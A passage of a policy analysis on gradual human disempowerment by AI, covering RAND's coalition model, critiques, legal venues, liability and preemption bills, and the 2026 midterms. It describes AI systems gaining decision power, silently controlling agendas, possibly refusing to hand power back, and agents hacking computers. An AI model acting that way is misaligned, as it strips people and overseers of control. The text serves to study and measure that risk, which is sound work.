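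Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Kasirzadeh expects a triggering event, while Kulveit and colleagues think the failure could happen without one. Sahoo blames institutions that come to see human judgement as slow and costly, and so bypass it. In an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one commenter doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could cheaply align each AI system with its designers' intentions. On that view, governments should concentrate on the systems themselves, because people with reliable AI could use it to protect their interests.

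An expert community may not need complete agreement. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions that shared some common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. Structural researchers could similarly work together on measurement while arguing about where the process leads. They would find it harder to agree on a wider strategy. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe debates over AGI strategy as polarised and want to turn them towards concrete proposals.

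### A way to measure lost agency

The most developed candidate for a shared test comes from RAND, an American research institute. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They describe three ways for people to lose collective agency:

- In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions.
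- In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power alongside people.
- In agenda control, AI systems shape which options people get to consider.

The model tracks decisive coalitions, groups that can settle an outcome if their members agree. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

A simplified example shows what these measures could detect. Suppose a licensing board of five people decides by majority. Any three members can decide a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. If the board gives two of its seats to AI systems, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people. If the board instead shrinks to three people, any two can decide a case, and there are only three minimal coalitions.

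Agenda control is harder to detect. If an AI system sorts 200 applications and shows the five people only 20, all ten coalitions still consist entirely of people. An auditor who counted votes would find nothing wrong, and the board would not know which applications it had not seen.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that governments monitor how far they are from this point. This distance is something definite to monitor, but it does not show when recovery becomes impossible in practice. A small group of people who decided everything would also seem to fit the formal description, so an auditor would have to check separately who the coalition's members were.

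In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggested simpler warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. He stressed the trend in these measures, because each act of delegation may make sense by itself. He added that people might be unable to reverse the process, because AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

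If officials override 10 percent of a system's recommendations one year and 2 percent five years later, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. An agency could tell the difference by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making, and such tests would make those audits more convincing.

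The model has already reached people outside the research community. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, explained the model's three pathways with examples such as algorithms that decide on loans and hospital systems that rank patients for care. But press coverage does not show that the model is valid, and its equations cannot show this either until somebody applies them to real institutions.

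### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that researchers who study gradual AI risk have left society out of their scenarios. He accepts that AI risk may build up gradually, and he credits Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues with looking beyond technology. But he thinks they extrapolate present trends and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his reading, people in these scenarios watch their own decline with little organised opposition.

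Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change the path:

- People respond to what they believe about AI. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread fear of AI could have large effects whether or not it is accurate.
- Those who lose jobs or autonomy may organise, as the Luddites did against textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Workers and firms that depend on AI may organise to defend it.
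- Early choices can be hard to undo. He gives the example of railways, where the British Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight over the width of tracks.
- Countries have different institutions. The EU's stronger social protection may soften job losses, so a uniform global decline is unlikely.
- Some people will become attached to AI companions, while others will resist systems that seem to restrict their freedom.

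He argues that together these mechanisms make several futures possible. AI may lead to disempowerment, but it may also lead to regulation, revolt or violent conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". He also coins the term "social singularity" for a point at which people's expectations of a technological breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development before the breakthrough happens. A prediction of AI dominance could therefore help prevent that dominance.

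Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, because they expect strikes and protests to lose force as AI replaces workers. Jedlička notes that they also expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a revolt, but he thinks they treat the possibility too briefly. Both positions could be right at different times, if resistance is strong while workers are still needed and weak afterwards. Jedlička's examples are not clear evidence that resistance succeeds, since he concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived.

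A scenario of what will happen if nobody intervenes does not rule out intervention. The criticism is stronger against claims that disempowerment is likely, because those claims depend on how people will respond. Jedlička does not estimate how likely his own branches are, and he says he has not produced a predictive model.

The disagreement affects which remedy officials would choose. A government that accepted Jedlička's account would worry about unrest and might start with redistribution and protected roles for workers, which he says could prevent conflict. A government that accepted Kulveit and colleagues' account would also ask whether redistribution made citizens more dependent on the state. Sociologists and historians could help settle how often organised resistance has changed the course of a technology, but few of them work on structural AI risk.

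### Whose warnings carry authority

People who warn of a sudden loss of control have more famous supporters. On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others put their names to a paper giving this warning. Hinton and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Pachocki and Clark work for companies that build the most advanced systems. Officials who want to know whether developers can control a model have good reason to listen to them.

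Their expertise suits that question better than it suits slow risk. Whether a state would neglect citizens whose taxes it did not need is a question for political scientists and economists. Kulveit and colleagues include well-known AI researchers, but much of their argument is about institutions, which are outside their main field, and Jedlička finds that part thin. Adding labour economists and scholars of oil states would give such a group a stronger claim to authority, in Haas's sense, than adding another well-known computer scientist.

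The sudden-risk camp has weaknesses too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects their fears, so officials can choose which eminent experts to follow, as Governor Newsom could when he considered SB 1047. Company scientists also have a financial stake in the rules. But this camp can point to demonstrations, such as the summer's hacking incidents. Slow-risk researchers have no single finding comparable to the Antarctic ozone hole, which surprised even specialists.

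### More findings or more advocacy?

Some people in AI safety think the field already knows enough and should spend more effort persuading officials. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, makes this case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher.

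Segerie cites a count of senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, which found 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. He thinks officials need to hear a message many times from independent people, because even long doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He argues against waiting for a disaster, because people recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. He discloses that his organisation does the work he wants others to fund.

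Readers challenged parts of Segerie's argument. His team had found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation. A commenter who used an AI model to read the submissions for meaning found that 108, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie accepted that his search was too narrow, but said that only about nine described an existential threat. Another commenter doubted that current safety practices were good enough to justify the shift. A professional advocate agreed with Segerie overall but defended research on audiences, because some messages fail or backfire. The advocate also expected votes and money to influence US politicians more than private conversations would.

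Segerie's argument is strongest for measures that experts have already worked out, such as incident reporting and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He accepts that open questions need more research, and limits on dependence are closer to an open question. It makes sense for advocates to ask a finance minister for better statistics or audits now, but they need more research before they can say where a limit should lie.

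The two activities can also conflict. Segerie admits that experts who look like campaigners may lose their access to policymakers, and suggests that some people should work inside institutions and others outside. He also wants researchers to publish specific predictions in advance so that they earn credit when they are right, which would help with the missing test of validity. Structural researchers could predict, for example, that staff in agencies that adopt AI will catch fewer planted errors after three years. If the prediction failed, they would have to revise their claims, as Haas expected of an epistemic community.

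### Institutions that could lend standing

Official bodies could give these findings an authority that independent researchers cannot. Statistical agencies are trusted to publish the same measure every year, and the US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI. It could also ask whether a person reviews the AI's output. These agencies do not usually say what their figures mean for democracy, so researchers would have to interpret them.

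National AI institutes have technical staff and access to companies. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US institute, could add the make-up of decision-making groups to its measures of AI risk. Political decisions also affect these institutes. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. An institute that mainly tests models for cyber and weapons risks may consider dependence outside its remit.

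Scientific assessments bring together experts whom governments have accepted, but they may lose content as a result. When Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, the campaigner Connor Leahy praised the effort but complained that it left out superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. Segerie describes about ten organisations that sent a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any risks, because they feared officials would stop reading. Structural risks may be less likely to be left out than extinction, because job losses and weakened skills sound less outlandish.

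Within government, audit offices seem the most promising hosts for a first test because they can demand records from agencies and report to parliaments. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Dutch algorithm resulted in wrongful demands that families repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands into poverty and led the government to resign. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public bodies used and found that six failed its basic requirements. Such an office could plant errors and measure override rates in its next audit, then repeat this every few years.

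## Should the case go to regulators, courts, legislatures or local governments?

An audit office can show a parliament how much government agencies rely on AI, but it usually cannot make them rely on it less. Advocates who want that change need a venue, which is an institution with authority to decide the issue. Venue shopping means taking an issue to the venue most likely to decide it favourably. Legislatures and some regulators are more promising than courts for a harm spread thinly over many people, because courts need a claimant with a definite loss. AI companies also shop for venues, and many want Congress to stop the states from writing their own rules.

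### How a new venue changes the issue

Baumgartner and Jones found that opponents of American nuclear power changed the industry's venues, the institutions that made decisions about it, as well as its image. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Opponents intervened in licensing hearings, sued, and complained to state utility regulators. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh a reactor's environmental effects. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

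Each move changed the question that officials had to answer. Engineers at the commission asked whether a design was safe enough, the court asked whether officials had obeyed an environmental law, and utility regulators asked whether customers would pay too much. Opponents who could not win on engineering could still win on procedure or cost. The question about dependence on AI would change in the same way. A labour board would treat it as a bargaining dispute and a city council would treat it as a purchasing decision, so each would miss part of the problem.

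In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (2003), Pralle concluded that advocacy groups choose venues partly by trial and error, and according to what they know and how they see themselves. Pralle studied campaigners against logging in British Columbia, where the provincial government and timber companies dominated forest policy. After years of working mainly within Canada, the campaigners asked American and European companies to stop buying the province's timber, and some buyers cancelled contracts. AI safety groups with technical staff and federal contacts may likewise keep taking their case to the federal government even when a state government would serve them better.

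Groups that lose in one venue have a reason to try another. Opponents of SB 1047 failed to stop it in California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Companies that dislike a state law can also ask a judge to strike it down or Congress to override it, so a victory at a lower level of government may not last.

### What each venue can do

| Venue | Who can start a case | Injury required | What it can order | Structural remedy it suits |
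|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The agency; the public can complain | A misleading claim, or substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid | Reports from companies, changes in conduct, sometimes payments | Compulsory reports on which decisions firms leave to AI |
| State attorneys general | The attorney general | A breach of state law, often without proof of individual loss | Penalties and injunctions through a court, or conditions in a settlement | Limits on products that encourage dependence |
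| Courts | A person, company or state that has suffered harm | A concrete loss that the defendant caused and the court can remedy | Damages and injunctions | Human review of a particular kind of decision |
| Congress | Any member can introduce a bill, but committee chairs control its progress | None | Laws, taxes, spending, subpoenas | Statistics on reliance, taxes on AI revenue |
| State legislatures | Any member | None | State laws, unless federal law overrides them | Public lists of automated decisions, bans on AI owning property |
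| Ballot measures and city councils | In about half the states, voters who collect enough signatures; in cities, usually council members | None | State or local laws, city purchasing rules | Limits on what a city's own agencies hand to AI |
| European Commission | The Commission, which proposes most EU laws; anyone can complain | None for a new law; a breach of EU law for enforcement | Draft laws, fines, required changes to AI models | Treating reliance as a risk that large developers must assess |
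| Labour authorities, such as the US National Labor Relations Board | Workers, unions or employers | A breach of labour law, such as a refusal to bargain | Orders to bargain, reinstatement, back pay | Bargaining over the effects of automation |
| Competition authorities | The authority; rivals and customers can complain | Harm to competition | Blocked mergers, bans on certain practices, sometimes break-ups through a court | Enough suppliers that users can leave one |

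Legislatures, councils and voters deciding ballot measures can act without proof of injury if a majority agrees. Regulators and courts don't need a majority, but they can act only on harms the law already recognises.

Among the regulators, the FTC has the most useful power for measuring reliance, because it can order companies to answer questions for a general study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It did this in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots. In a similar study, it could ask large employers which decisions they leave to AI. The FTC could do this whatever it finds in its investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026.

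The FTC has also become less willing to pursue unintended harm. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FTC's two sitting commissioners stopped using disparate impact theories, under which a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. These were among the few legal theories that did not require someone to have bad motives. Future commissioners could revive these theories, but the president nominates commissioners.

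State attorneys general are elected in most states and can move quickly. According to *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025), Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2025. He said they had presented chatbots as professional therapy tools without medical credentials or oversight. Because his objection was to misleading marketing, the same legal theory would be unlikely to apply to a company that marketed its chatbot honestly, even if users came to depend on it.

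City councils have limited powers, but they can apply them to their own agencies. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki published registers of the algorithms they use. In 2021, New York City passed a law that requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. Local campaigns against data centres have drawn more attention, but they do not limit delegation to AI.

Competition authorities could make the problem worse, because more rivalry between AI suppliers lowers prices and gives employers another reason to automate. If the hammer makers in the CBS News story agreed to keep their workers, they might break competition law. A legislature could lawfully require them all to keep their workers.

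### Why diffuse harm struggles in court

Suppose 300 employers in a county replace staff with AI, and the county's tax revenue falls by a third. If the county sued one of them, that employer could show that revenue would have fallen almost as far if it had kept its staff. The ordinary legal test of causation is the "but-for" test, under which the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test for structural risk, so a purely structural harm tends to fail the but-for test.

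Courts sometimes relax that test. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard a case about women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers according to each one's market share. A court could in principle divide responsibility among AI suppliers in a similar way, although each woman in the DES case had a diagnosable illness.

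The lack of a definite injury is harder to overcome. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, legal experts told a congressional discussion that a negligence claim generally needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a legally recognised injury caused by that failure. Workers who lose their jobs to automation suffer a real loss, but employers usually have a legal right to automate. Negligence law does not recognise a small loss of influence over government as an injury.

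Federal courts also require standing, which means a claimant must have a concrete injury of their own, not just a complaint that everyone shares equally. Congress cannot remove this requirement by granting a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A federal law let them sue, but the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses had standing to claim damages for the false flags.

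States have had more success. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Although climate change harmed everyone, the state could sue partly because rising seas threatened land it owned. A state whose income-tax receipts fell as firms automated might try a similar argument, but it would be unlikely to succeed, since federal courts have usually treated a general loss of tax revenue as too indirect an injury.

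Courts work better when an AI system makes a decision about a particular person. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a company that sells applicant-screening software to employers. This matters for structural risk because one supplier may screen applicants for many employers, so a ruling against it could change far more decisions than a ruling against one employer. But a victory for the claimants might make the software fairer without reducing employers' reliance on it.

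Even a clear injury is harder to trace to its cause when several companies' systems work together. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes an agent that takes a user's request and passes parts of it to agents from other companies, which may pass them on. No person chose that combination of agents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of the companies involved should pay. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of which agent did what. Those records would also show how much work organisations hand to AI, so advocates of better statistics have a reason to support the requirement.

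### What the CLAIM Act would change

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to the National Law Review, developers would be liable under federal law when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. State liability laws would stay in force.

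The draft would help when no human culprit can be found. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could hold the developer liable without finding a person who had told the agent to do it. The draft would do much less about structural harm, which mostly comes from lawful acts. A person may lawfully sort job applications, write a minister's speech or advise a lonely customer every evening, so an AI system could do all of these without making its developer liable. Claimants would also still need a concrete injury to sue in federal court.

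The indirect effects could increase or reduce human involvement in decisions. Developers who had to pay for their agents' misconduct might have the agents ask for human approval before taking risky steps. But customers who felt sure that the developer would pay might delegate more. Much would depend on how the final text divides liability between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it.

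Other liability proposals share this limit:

- The AI LEAD Act would treat a company that uses an AI system as its developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals among those who could sue.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop it.
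- A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. But it covers only catastrophic harm, as Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, sets out.

All of these bills require an event with a specific date, so they suit the summer's hacking incidents better than a slow loss of influence. Hawley made that fit explicit at a Senate hearing on 30 September, when he compared AI agents to faulty goods and said that manufacturers pay when a defective product hurts people (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Advocates who accept that comparison will find it difficult to complain about a product that works exactly as its buyer wants.

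### How early state bills became partisan

Legislatures can act without an injured claimant, but they need votes, and party loyalty can decide those. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how AI bills attracted or avoided partisan conflict in US states between 2019 and 2022 in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also used votes, hearings and testimony to study four cases in which a state enacted AI regulation.

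The survey found broad agreement on general points. About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with small differences between the parties. The parties agreed less on methods. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. On the automation of labour, 30 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

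These figures are uncertain because only about 2 percent of legislators replied. A third of those, roughly 43 people, were Democrats. In a group that small, chance alone could produce a 12-point gap or hide a real one. The case studies are more informative because they record what legislators did.

| Law | Focus of the debate | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, tools that assess defendants before trial | Moved from racial bias to transparency | The bail industry backed the bill | Unanimous in the end |
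| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interviews | Notice and consent | No witnesses at the committee stage | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment requiring reports on applicants' race | Discrimination | Some legislators worried about the burden on small firms | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, AI in insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups | Party line |
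| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, in schools as well as policing | Six academics in favour, few industry opponents | Bipartisan |

In Idaho, the bill's sponsor first asked for proof that the tools were free of bias. After opponents disputed that the tools discriminated, he asked only that the public be able to inspect them. An American Civil Liberties Union representative also shifted the debate from criminal justice to the state's use of AI by telling legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

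Advocates can keep a bill in the same legislature but attach it to a different policy subsystem, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Venue shopping, by contrast, means looking for a different institution. Colorado's facial recognition bill combined education with policing and so avoided some of the usual party conflict over crime.

The Idaho case suggests that a list of public agencies' AI decisions is more likely to be adopted if it is presented as a transparency measure than as one about jobs or inequality. It also shows that industries threatened by AI can be useful allies. Bail insurers stood to lose business if risk assessments led judges to release more defendants without bail. Translators, radiologists or insurance agents might similarly support limits on automation in their fields. They would be protecting their income, though, and Jacobson and colleagues expect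 disrupted industries to adapt or disappear over time.

An easy consensus may also be worth little. One Illinois legislator warned that notice alone could give employers cover to use AI, and Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans supported light rules because the rules implicitly endorsed the technology. This is a serious objection for people worried about dependence, because a notice requirement might speed up delegation by making it look properly regulated. A right to human review of decisions would be harder to pass but less likely to backfire.

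The four cases cannot show how partisanship defeats bills, because the researchers chose only bills that became law. Jacobson and colleagues also think the bipartisan period is ending. Developers now coordinate their lobbying more, and AI has become linked to issues already associated with one party.

### The fight over preemption

States were passing AI laws while Congress passed almost none, so companies had a strong reason to move the contest to Washington. In 2025 the Senate almost unanimously rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, part of a budget bill, even though Republicans had proposed the ban and controlled the Senate. Another attempt failed during negotiations over that year's defence bill.

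President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which told White House officials to recommend a federal law overriding state AI rules that conflicted with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts or Congress to act. Jones Walker points out that Congress could restrict money for such lawsuits.

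In June 2026 Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for the largest developers, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

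Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with the same four co-sponsors. It covers audits, incident reports and risk plans, and would create a uniform national standard for reporting on catastrophic risk, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which makes broad preemption much less likely once the new Congress meets. The old Congress could still attach it to a must-pass bill, such as an extension of government funding beyond 11 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a panel at which the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A technology industry representative replied that differing state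 rules fall hardest on small businesses. Neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate on the panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. As of early December, state AI laws remained in force, and the main federal threat to them was litigation.

### Whether safety groups should have taken the deal

Several AI safety groups rejected the June draft, although it contained much of what they had asked for. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing minimum in state law into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that states had already done more for children and consumers. The union federation AFL-CIO also criticised the preemption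 (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), while two technology trade associations supported the draft.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet, but judged that its preemption made it harmful overall unless Congress changed it.

Anton Leicht, the commentator who worries about populist alliances, thinks the groups chose badly. In *The Flood*, he attributes their decision to two bets. The first is that waiting helps them, because public concern and state laws will keep improving the deal that Congress offers. The second is that they need the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. The unions and child-safety groups in that alliance would never trade away state laws for narrow protection against catastrophic risk. Leicht calls both bets reasonable, but he thinks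 attacking Trahan taught other politicians to avoid AI safety unless they agree with the groups on everything. He admits the draft would probably have failed anyway.

Events have so far gone better for the groups than Leicht expected. All six politicians behind the draft later introduced the FRONTIER Act, and one of them, Scott Peters, said comments from researchers and civil society had produced a better bill. Trahan's next proposal, the CLAIM Act, leaves state law in place. Leicht could answer that the politicians who were frightened off never appear in the record. The groups' patience has also not produced a federal safety law, and their first bet will succeed only if the next Congress passes something stronger.

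Advocates of limits on dependence had less reason to oppose the draft, because most of their remedies concern how organisations use AI, which the draft left to the states. The exception would be a rule about design, such as a requirement that models leave the final decision to a person by default, which a court might treat as regulating development. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft also told the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI use to their surveys. These questions would produce something close to the statistics Kulveit and colleagues want, but Trahan's office did not mention them when describing the narrower FRONTIER Act. Advocates could ask for the survey questions in a separate bill, which would need no preemption.

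## Who could act as a policy entrepreneur, and when?

Even a modest bill on survey questions needs somebody to write it, find sponsors and have it ready when Congress is willing to act. Political scientists call such a person a policy entrepreneur. John Kingdon popularized the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which explains why governments suddenly adopt proposals they have ignored for years. The November 2026 elections may have opened a favourable period for AI legislation. Politicians have several proposals ready on catastrophic accidents, but very few on dependence.

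### Three streams and a window

Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s, mostly about health and transport. He described three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because an indicator changes, a disaster or scandal occurs, or an existing programme goes wrong.
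- In the policy stream, specialists circulate and revise proposals, often for years. The survivors tend to be technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the specialists' values.
- In the politics stream, the public mood shifts, interest groups apply pressure and governments change.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. The entrepreneur's main task is to join the three, which Kingdon called coupling. A disaster, an election or a scheduled event such as a budget can open a window. The window closes when attention moves on or when officials feel they have done enough.

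Policy entrepreneurs often have a solution before they find a problem it could solve. Supporters of federal money for urban public transport presented it first as a remedy for congestion, then for pollution and later for energy shortages. People who want human review of automated decisions could likewise present it as a response to layoffs, wrongly refused benefits or denied medical care, depending on what worries the public.

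In *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation*, Michael Mintrom (1997) tested whether policy entrepreneurs matter by studying school choice proposals in 48 US states between 1987 and 1992. States with an active entrepreneur were more likely to consider school choice and to adopt it, even after he controlled for other influences. The result probably overstates the entrepreneurs' effect, because some may have chosen states where they already expected to succeed. In later work, Mintrom and Phillipa Norman wrote that effective entrepreneurs read the political context well, define problems in ways that attract allies, build teams, and lead by example, for instance by running a pilot.

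Paul Cairney (2018) gives similar advice in *Three Habits of Successful Policy Entrepreneurs*. Successful entrepreneurs tell a persuasive story and don't swamp officials with evidence. They develop a solution before the problem gets attention, because afterwards it is too late. They also adapt to where they work. In national politics an entrepreneur resembles a surfer waiting for a wave, but in a small state or city one person can do more to change the conditions.

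Structural researchers are weakest on the second habit. They also lack an indicator for the problem stream, since no official series tracks how many decisions people have handed to AI. They need such a series to attract the attention that would get it funded.

### What happened to AI ethics in Washington

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's theory to examine an earlier set of concerns about AI. He coded 63 strategic documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020, recording the problems, solutions, events and indicators in each, and who was supposed to take part in decisions. He asked whether AI policy followed a traditional approach to innovation, led by experts and aimed at growth and geopolitical advantage, or a newer approach built around social goals and public participation. AI was a good test because demands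 for ethics and participation were unusually loud, so any change in technology policy should have been visible there.

Advocates had drawn a great deal of attention to AI ethics, perhaps more than the ethics of any earlier technology had received. But the events and indicators in the documents were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and most of the solutions were conventional, such as more research funding, wider access to data and a larger skilled workforce. The documents made specific proposals on privacy, transparency and trust, but often justified them as ways to get consumers to adopt AI. They proposed less on inequality and human rights. Nearly every document called for public participation, but most concrete recommendations assigned the work to experts from industry or government.

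Schiff offers three preliminary explanations. Privacy has technical fixes, which makes it easier to act on. Reducing inequality would challenge the goal of innovation and may not be acceptable to American officials. Finally, agency staff interpret government-wide statements through their usual habits and tools. His evidence consists of documents, so it cannot show what agencies did afterwards, and it ends about two years before ChatGPT's release.

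Efforts to reduce dependence on AI would probably suffer more from this treatment than privacy protections would. A privacy rule still protects privacy when it is adopted to increase the use of AI, but a measure meant to reduce reliance defeats its purpose if an agency adopts it to make people comfortable with more automation. Human review is vulnerable in this way, because a department could advertise its reviewers and then automate twice as many decisions. Measurement is less vulnerable, because a list of automated decisions becomes public even if a department publishes it only to look modern.

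Schiff was hopeful about entrepreneurs who could turn social concerns into concrete solutions, and thought they might find a willing audience. The new Congress will test whether they do.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on Associated Press race calls. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reported that by early December they had 260 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December. President Trump can still veto bills, so these majorities are less powerful than they look. The table assumes every member votes and Democrats stay united.

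| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Trump said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto", but that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. In September he had said that existing powers were enough to deal with technology companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this as a sign that he would not sign new AI rules. At the time, Senate leaders of both parties were discussing a requirement that developers take reasonable precautions.

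AI also competes with other priorities. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda of living costs, health coverage and oversight of the administration.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same question as also covering AI. But Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found only 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option.

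Both results can be right, because people often say an issue matters when asked about it by name, but most put something else first when they have to choose. Even Buchanan's respondents listed AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

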